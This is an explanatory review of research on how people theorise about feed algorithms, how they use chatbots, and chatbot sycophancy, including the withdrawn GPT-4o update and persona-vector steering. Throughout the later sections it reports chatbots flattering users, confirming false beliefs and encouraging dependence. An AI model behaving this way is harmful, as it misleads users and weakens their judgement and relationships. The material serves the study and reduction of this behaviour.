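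The formula makes the consequences of a rule easy to calculate, but it takes several things as given that researchers can learn only from people. The first is what they believe. Most users of a feed do not know *f*. They act on a belief about it, which we can write as *f̂*, and choose the *x′* that maximises

*f̂(x′) − c(x, x′)*

If the teacher had heard that nine videos were enough, she would have made one more at a cost of 0.60 and gained nothing. Michael's carefully worded announcement may have been wasted effort of the same kind.

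It is also hard for an outsider to know how burdensome a tactic is for the person using it. A platform could estimate how long a video takes to make, but not how embarrassed someone feels about liking their own post. The formula also treats the cook's extra recipe and the reposter's extra clips alike, although the site's operators would presumably welcome the recipe and resent the clips. Cotter's influencers and Ziewitz's consultants constantly made such distinctions, and some would refuse a tactic that is optimal under the formula. A modeller could add a large penalty for breaking a norm, but would have to talk to people to learn which norms they hold. The formula also leaves out the option of quitting, which the woman who left Facebook chose.

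### How accurate folk theories are

Interviews can show that people hold a theory of how a platform ranks content, but usually not whether the theory is right, because the platform keeps its ranking secret. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) by building 25 feed algorithms. They randomly assigned 1,250 Americans to the algorithms, about 50 to each, and told them nothing about how their algorithm worked.

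Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with likes, replies, views and dates shown as usual. The algorithm's highest-ranked posts were at the top, and some that it ranked very low were at the bottom. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and guessed which the algorithm would rank higher. They received feedback during practice but not during the test. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

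Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. For each condition, the table gives an example of a feed that failed only that condition.

| Condition | Meaning | A feed that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind | Ranked posts by how much of their punctuation was commas |
| Compact | The ranking follows one idea, or several that people see as one | Put well-written posts first if they had many likes, and badly written ones first if they had few |
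| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Ranked posts by likes, with random errors added |

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the rest was 61.6%. Three of the five used complex models to judge how toxic, how factual in tone or how well written a post was. The comma rule needs only a few lines of code, but hardly anyone thinks of commas when looking at a political feed. People can therefore find a complex model easier to predict than a simple rule whose code is fully readable.

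The theory is less impressive than the gap in accuracy suggests. An algorithm counts as aligned if people who apply its idea get the same results as it does, which nearly means that they can predict it. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met each condition. But they registered their hypothesis in advance, and the failures of the comma feed and others like it do not follow from the definition of alignment.

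People who were wrong tended to make the same mistake. Among participants whose feed did not depend on likes, replies or other engagement, 44% thought that it did. This resembles the Facebook users' personal engagement and popularity theories. Assuming that engagement matters may serve people fairly well on a real platform, since most large feeds do rank by some kind of engagement. This habit could also explain why people keep a theory after moving to a platform where it no longer applies.

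Vague theories also persisted. More than 50 participants said they added factors when practice questions contradicted their first idea. They might end up believing that the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, dates and particular politicians, without saying how these combined. Such a theory is hard to refute because some combination will fit almost any result, but it is little use for prediction. People whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55%.

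A person can also predict a ranking well for the wrong reasons. One participant guessed that the shorter post in each pair would rank higher and was right 87% of the time, although her feed ranked posts by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In the feed that ranked posts by likes alone, ranking by replies would have put every compared pair in the same order, so someone who thought the feed ranked by replies could have scored 100%.

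Such a theory is good enough for a reader who wants to know what will appear, but it can fail completely for a creator who wants to rise in the ranking. If the feed counts only likes, a creator who provokes replies will gain nothing unless the replies also bring likes. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty with probes, which detect information in a model that the model may not use. In the formula, a creator needs to know *f(x′)* for a post they have altered on purpose, and watching unaltered posts may not reveal it. Popowski and colleagues did not test whether people can change a post to get it ranked higher, but they suggest that future studies ask this.

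The participants' task was harder than ordinary use in some ways and easier in others. Participants had about 20 minutes, while real users have months and can learn from gossip. But the test feeds never changed, none was personalised, and the posts that participants compared were far apart in the ranking. Few of the algorithms resembled those that platforms use, and some were deliberately contrived. Popowski and colleagues expect many real feeds to be hard to predict because they combine too many unrelated aims. Some users misread the weights that X published, which suggests that disclosure alone does not make feeds predictable.

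The researchers recommend that platforms design feeds around ideas people recognise, so that users can predict them. But research on strategic classification suggests that writers may be able to exploit a predictable rule. One of the five predictable feeds ranked posts by how factual they sounded. Participants could tell which of two posts it would rank higher, and a writer who noticed the same pattern could move up the feed by stating an opinion as if it were a fact.

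## What people do with chatbots

Chatbot users say what they want in their own words, so their conversations record use in unusual detail, whereas researchers studying feeds have to infer what people wanted from their clicks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. The companies that hold these conversations can count what people ask for, but they rarely learn what people do with the answers. Researchers have to talk to people to find out how they think a chatbot works, and run trials to measure how using one affects them.

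### How Clio summarises private conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*.

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. The software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them into groups with k-means, a method that places each item with the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
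3. It discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Suppose a woman asks Claude to soften a message to her brother Paul in Leeds, who owes her £600. The first step might reduce this to "write a message to a relative about a debt". The conversation then goes into a group of similar ones about family disputes over money, under a broader heading such as writing assistance. An analyst sees only the group, and so can't see Paul's name or tell whether the woman sent the message.

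Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by having it sort 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change topic more than artificial ones, so accuracy in ordinary use may be lower. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the summaries, but they concede that they cannot guarantee privacy mathematically. The audit doesn't settle whether such summaries protect privacy, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from them.

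Clio's main advantage is that nobody has to choose categories beforehand. In a million conversations, it found people using Claude for web and app development, which Anthropic presumably expected, but also for dream interpretation and as the game master in role-playing games. Anthropic uses a less private version, which can identify accounts, to look for abuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations together revealed a coordinated operation. The private version would probably miss a single dangerous conversation, because it discards small groups by design.

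### A million messages to ChatGPT

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, started with fixed categories instead. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They excluded business accounts, logged-out users, people who said they were under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used to train models. After software removed identifying details, a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers then grouped the categories into seven topics.

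Three topics made up about 77% of ChatGPT use. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at about 29%, while writing and seeking information each accounted for about 24% by the middle of 2025. In two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change a text they had supplied. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

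Work-related messages more than tripled in the year from June 2024, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Other use grew even faster, so the work-related share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%.

The researchers checked the classifier against human readers on 149 public conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

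If two readers agree on 65% of messages and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is 0.45/0.80, or 0.56. This was the classifier's score for topics. Human readers scored only 0.47 with each other, so much of the disagreement comes from messages that fit several categories. The classifier scored 0.83 on whether a message was about work.

### Why surveys find more companionship

The 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection seems to conflict with surveys. Gizmodo cites one survey in which about a third of teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, and another in which about half of adult users had sought "psychological support" from a chatbot. The ChatGPT study excluded teenagers. Its classifier also chose self-expression, the topic that includes personal reflection, less often than human readers did, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

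But the figures also measure different things. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and half of them send four messages about a personal problem. Those 200 messages are only 2% of the total, yet 50% of the people have used the chatbot for support. The share of messages is what a company needs if it wants to know what its computers are used for. Anyone worried about the effect on users needs the share of people, along with whether a few people send most of the messages.

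### The company reports of 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular usage statistics, called Signals, based on a million messages a month. The table compares them with the 2025 paper, using figures from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

| Topic | Paper, July 2024 | Paper, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, June 2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
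| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |

Both series show a decline in writing, but they differ on information. Its share rose by ten points in a year in the paper and by less than two in Signals. Both series come from OpenAI and use the same classifier instructions, but their samples differ, and OpenAI has not explained the gap. A change of a few points in such statistics may therefore come from the method. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance had the largest share in September 2026, at 28.1%, and that coding help had fallen to 4.6%.

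The same release, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more workers are using ChatGPT to do other people's jobs* reports a separate OpenAI analysis of more than 800,000 work messages, in which 43.5% of job-specific requests belonged to a profession other than the user's own. For example, a shopkeeper might ask ChatGPT to check a contract. The figure excludes common tasks such as writing and scheduling, so it is not a share of all work messages.

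One company's users can differ greatly from another's, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures describe chatbot users in general. Programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study, far above its share of ChatGPT messages. *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that 45.2% of the tasks people in India gave Claude belonged to software jobs.

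Logs also don't show how much a task matters to the person doing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study Anthropic released in November 2026, which covered 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered thinking of ideas and gathering data more important to their results. This may be because scientists give Claude the work it does well, or the work they would rather not do themselves.

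### Conversations that could lead people astray

Most usage reports count topics, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to count conversations that might harm the user. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these.

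| Potential for | A severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude to say what is right |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves many decisions, across several parts of life, to Claude |

The researchers used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

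A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe risks, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

When the researchers included moderate cases of any kind, they found potential harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs most often came from Claude's flattery or agreement, and less often from facts it invented. In the conversations with flattery or agreement, the user's claims usually grew more elaborate as Claude kept confirming them.

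Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Those in the second group had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

The severe rates could also be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would account for 0.05% of all conversations, or two thirds of the reported 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The differences between subjects are large enough to be more trustworthy.

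The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose that out of 100 ratings, 40 are complaints about plain errors and two concern potentially harmful conversations. If a better model reduces the complaints to ten, the same two conversations rise from 2% to 2.9% of the ratings.

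Users gave potentially harmful conversations more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People don't know that their false beliefs are false, so their ratings don't reflect the harm. A company that trained its chatbot to earn thumbs up could therefore make this problem worse without noticing.

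### Companies as students of their own products

Anthropic published this result although it reflects badly on Claude, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish, and no outsider can rerun the analysis on the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data. OpenAI presented the ChatGPT study as evidence of economic value, but the researchers inferred that value from the kinds of help people asked for and did not measure what anyone gained.

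Claims about quality need the most caution. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) repeats Anthropic's finding that 93% of Claude conversations produced useful outcomes. Usefulness is hard to judge from text. When Chatterji and colleagues had a model infer from users' messages whether they were satisfied, it agreed little with human readers (κ = 0.14), who agreed only slightly more with each other (κ = 0.20).

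Privacy rules also limit the companies' own researchers. Those on the ChatGPT study didn't read users' messages, so they couldn't go back to a puzzling conversation as an interviewer could return to a puzzling remark. But the companies publish their classifier instructions, so another company could apply Anthropic's to its own chatbot. If it found much lower rates of the same problem, Anthropic would have a harder time attributing the problem to users.

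Outsiders can study conversations that people agree to share. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from users of a third-party chatbot who consented to publication for research. OpenAI's team tested its classifiers on WildChat and released labels for 100,000 of the messages, so anyone can check them. But donated conversations reflect the people who donate and the site that collects them. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, while LMSYS, another public collection, had more users testing what a model could do.

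Researchers could also ask people to donate their full chat histories, which Europeans can request from a company, as Uber's drivers did with their trip records. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, but a full history would show one person's conversations over months, and researchers could ask the donor what happened next. Donors would probably hold back their most private conversations, though, which matter most for studying dependence.

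### What people think a chatbot is

Conversations with chatbots contain few clues to how people think they work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that in an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, even though 42% had never used one. Explaining how a chatbot produces its answers is harder. *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reports that people interviewed in the United States and India lacked words for this process and used human ones such as "thinking".

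In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study these folk theories. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what they could expect of it. They formed these theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Focus groups let researchers watch people develop such ideas together. But a confident speaker can persuade the rest, so focus groups are a poor way to count how many people hold a theory.

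Li and colleagues found that these theories shape how people use chatbots, much as folk theories of feeds shape what people post. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may type three keywords and trust the answer as they would a web page, while someone who thinks of it as a well-read assistant may explain the problem at length and ask for a second draft. The two may get answers of very different quality from the same model.

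Companies can influence what people believe about chatbots by how they present them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that describing language models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. Other researchers study people who try to make chatbots break their rules.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

None of these methods can show whether chatbots make people lonelier, since lonely people may use chatbots more. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Before and after the four weeks, participants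 answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The assigned conditions made little clear difference. An early version of the paper reported that voice had some advantages over text for loneliness and dependence, and that these advantages shrank among heavy users, but a revised version reported no significant effects of the conditions. Most consistently, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

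But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or loneliness may have caused heavy use. Every group also used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show how participants would have felt after four weeks without one. A stronger trial would pay some people to stop, as the studies of quitting Facebook did.

OpenAI also searched more than three million conversations for emotional language and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average over all users could easily hide serious harm to this group. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, and neither found clear long-term benefits to well-being.

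### Developers who felt faster

Researchers have to ask people whether they feel lonely, but they can time how fast people work. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had known for years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude models of the time.

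The programmers expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%, and it applies to people who knew their code unusually well. Someone new to a project might have saved time with the same tools. The error in the programmers' estimates is more certain, because they estimated a 20% saving and even the lower end of that interval is a slowdown. They may have noticed how quickly the assistant wrote code and overlooked the time they spent waiting for it, checking its work and correcting it. Or the work may have felt shorter because it took less effort.

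METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated AI's benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

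The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to present tools, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Most Claude users in Anthropic's 2026 report said they had become more productive. They may well be right, but METR's programmers were just as sure and were mistaken, even though they were experts who had estimated each task individually. People can say whether they enjoy working with a chatbot and intend to continue, but finding out how much time it saves requires timing their work.

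### The same model with different users

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment without users. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. The researchers had a Claude model generate 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Another Claude model then wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model chose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to encourage dependence as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither pushed Claude towards such answers nor reliably discouraged them. An engineer could look inside Claude for whatever produces them.

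But the experiment cannot show how often people bring such problems to Claude, and the overall rate of harm depends heavily on that. Take a model that is potentially harmful in 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of those about software, and suppose its users talk about nothing else. If 80% of their conversations are about software, the overall rate is

*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%*

If 80% are about relationships, it is

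*0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.6%*

The rate nearly triples without any change to the model. The programmers' lost time also depended on how well they knew the project, because a newcomer would have taken longer without AI. An engineer could not learn from the model that a user sent the message it drafted and later regretted it, unless the user came back and said so.

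## Sycophancy studied from outside and from inside

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Social scientists have tested how it affects people who ask for advice, and interpretability researchers have looked for the activations behind it, so it is the best case for comparing the two approaches directly. The company best placed to notice sycophancy also once missed it in its checks.

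### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

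A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed prompts without users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and tracks their ratings and usage, people seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had experts talk at length with each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few experts' impressions, and it released the update because users had liked it.

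OpenAI thinks that user ratings also contributed to the problem. Training rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when the two signals are added with equal weight.

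| Weights (main signal, user ratings) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The answers are the same in both rows, but training favours honesty with the first set of weights and flattery with the second.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and no outsider can check it against the training records. Its account of the tests is more credible because it embarrasses the company. The A/B test measured whether real users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Adding more users would have made the misleading result more precise. Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and they had no figures. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement.

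### What users missed when GPT-4o went

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. After protests it temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in early 2026 it announced that software developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Protesters using the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". The paper suggests that research on attachment could explain the protests as grief, rather than as a judgement that the new models were less capable.

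Other users gave more practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business" and another who wanted to choose whom to talk to. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user reports crying all morning, and an English-speaking user complains that the new model contradicts itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. Of these, 30% were about experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI, and almost 10% were about users' rights and AI governance.

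People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. They were also defending GPT-4o as it was after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so their posts do not show that they wanted that update's flattery back. Someone who misses a model's warmth may miss its patience, its style or its habit of agreeing. Researchers have to vary the agreement and hold the rest constant to separate these.

### Advice that takes the user's side

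Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model accepts a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a form that is harder to verify. They call it social sycophancy, and it occurs when a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has contradicted the user's statement but still flattered the user.

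They compared 11 models with people, using

*endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + disapproving answers)*

| Material | Items | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

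The article does not make clear whether "48% higher" means that the models' rate was 1.48 times the human rate (about 58%) or 48 percentage points above it (87%). The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. The endorsement rate also leaves out answers that took no explicit position, so for a typical model only 885 answers to the requests for advice, or 29%, counted. An earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the pattern held under other ways of counting. It also reports that the GPT-4o tested predated the withdrawn update that made the news, so models were already endorsing people readily before that update.

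Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The percentages compare people who got the endorsing version with people who got the critical one.

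| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The study measured willingness to repair by combining questions about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor the label saying who wrote the reply changed these effects, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Telling people that advice comes from a machine would therefore probably not protect them from these effects.

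Participants nevertheless preferred the endorsing version. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", so at least some did not see its replies as flattery. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may explain why people felt less need to apologise.

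The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale in how strongly they believed they were right. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that such a group is hard to design because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

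It is also unclear what counts as harm in the live chat, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had at least judged the case. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later made up with the other person.

If people return to a chatbot that flatters them, companies have little commercial reason to stop the flattery. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested commented directly on the study. But OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so companies do not always follow this incentive.

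### Finding a direction for sycophancy

In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

1. Software turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, one asking the model to be sycophantic and the other asking it not to be.
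2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. A second language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers average the activations at one layer for the sycophantic answers, do the same for the others, and subtract:

*v = average activation (sycophantic) − average activation (not sycophantic)*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction with length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). To monitor a new answer, researchers project its activation onto this direction, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does for other traits. An activation of (2, 1) gives

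*0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0*

On the same scale, the sycophantic average scores 4.0 and the other average −1.0, so this answer is somewhat closer to the sycophantic average. To steer the model as it writes, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activation, or subtract a multiple to suppress the trait. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

Researchers can also steer a model during fine-tuning, or further training. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic examples normally learns to be sycophantic. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it.

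How well the vector works depends on the examples used to build it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared vectors built from cases in which a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The best vectors came from replies in which the model explicitly conceded, with a phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake."

### What steering costs

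In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on sycophantic examples, with preventative steering at various strengths. To check for side effects, they measured the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and how often the models complied with harmful requests. Earlier work had recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, finding that scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points at any strength, but their results on harmful requests were less reassuring.

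| Model | Sycophancy left at full strength | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Unsafe compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

HarmBench is a collection of requests that a model should refuse. XSTest was designed to find models that refuse too much, but it also contains unsafe requests, and Tang and colleagues counted how often the models complied with those. The two tests give conflicting results on whether steering made each model safer. Fine-tuning without steering had left the models sycophantic in 89–100% of cases, so steering reduced sycophancy but removed most of it only in Llama. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be chance, though the rise from 42% to 59% is less likely to be.

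Subtracting the vector while a model writes looked more effective, bringing sycophancy below 6% in every model with little loss of coherence. But Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, before any sycophantic training, so the two methods were not tested on the same task. They also did not test this method on MMLU or harmful requests, so it is unclear whether it weakens other abilities.

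Steering vectors that were not made to target sycophancy can also reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. Selected roles worked 68% as well as a vector made for sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% as well in a Qwen model. Apart from a check of 16 facts, the paper did not test how the roles affected general ability. If a push towards scepticism works almost as well as the targeted vector, successful steering is weak evidence that the targeted vector represents the cause of sycophancy.

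### One mechanism or several?

A persona vector represents sycophancy as one trait, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 when it would otherwise give the right answer. It shows genuine agreement if the user claims 6 and it says 6. The third behaviour is praising the user, for example with "You are brilliant", whatever the answer.

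The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour in the same way as a persona vector, then compared the directions layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 this had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. The model therefore seems to represent early that it is agreeing, and only later whether the claim is true, although the output may be the same.

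Steering supported the division. Pushing the Qwen model along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and no other behaviour by more than 1.0. The separation also held, less cleanly, on questions about popular misconceptions and in longer conversations, but the study did not test praise in such realistic settings. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single vector can still work because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour and shifts them together. A developer who uses such a vector could weaken genuine agreement along with the sycophantic kind, or suppress flattery but leave false agreement.

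The answer may also differ between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from adopting a user's opinion. They trained probes on the activations for one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. A probe scores 1 if it ranks every sycophantic answer above every non-sycophantic one, and 0.5 is chance.

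| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

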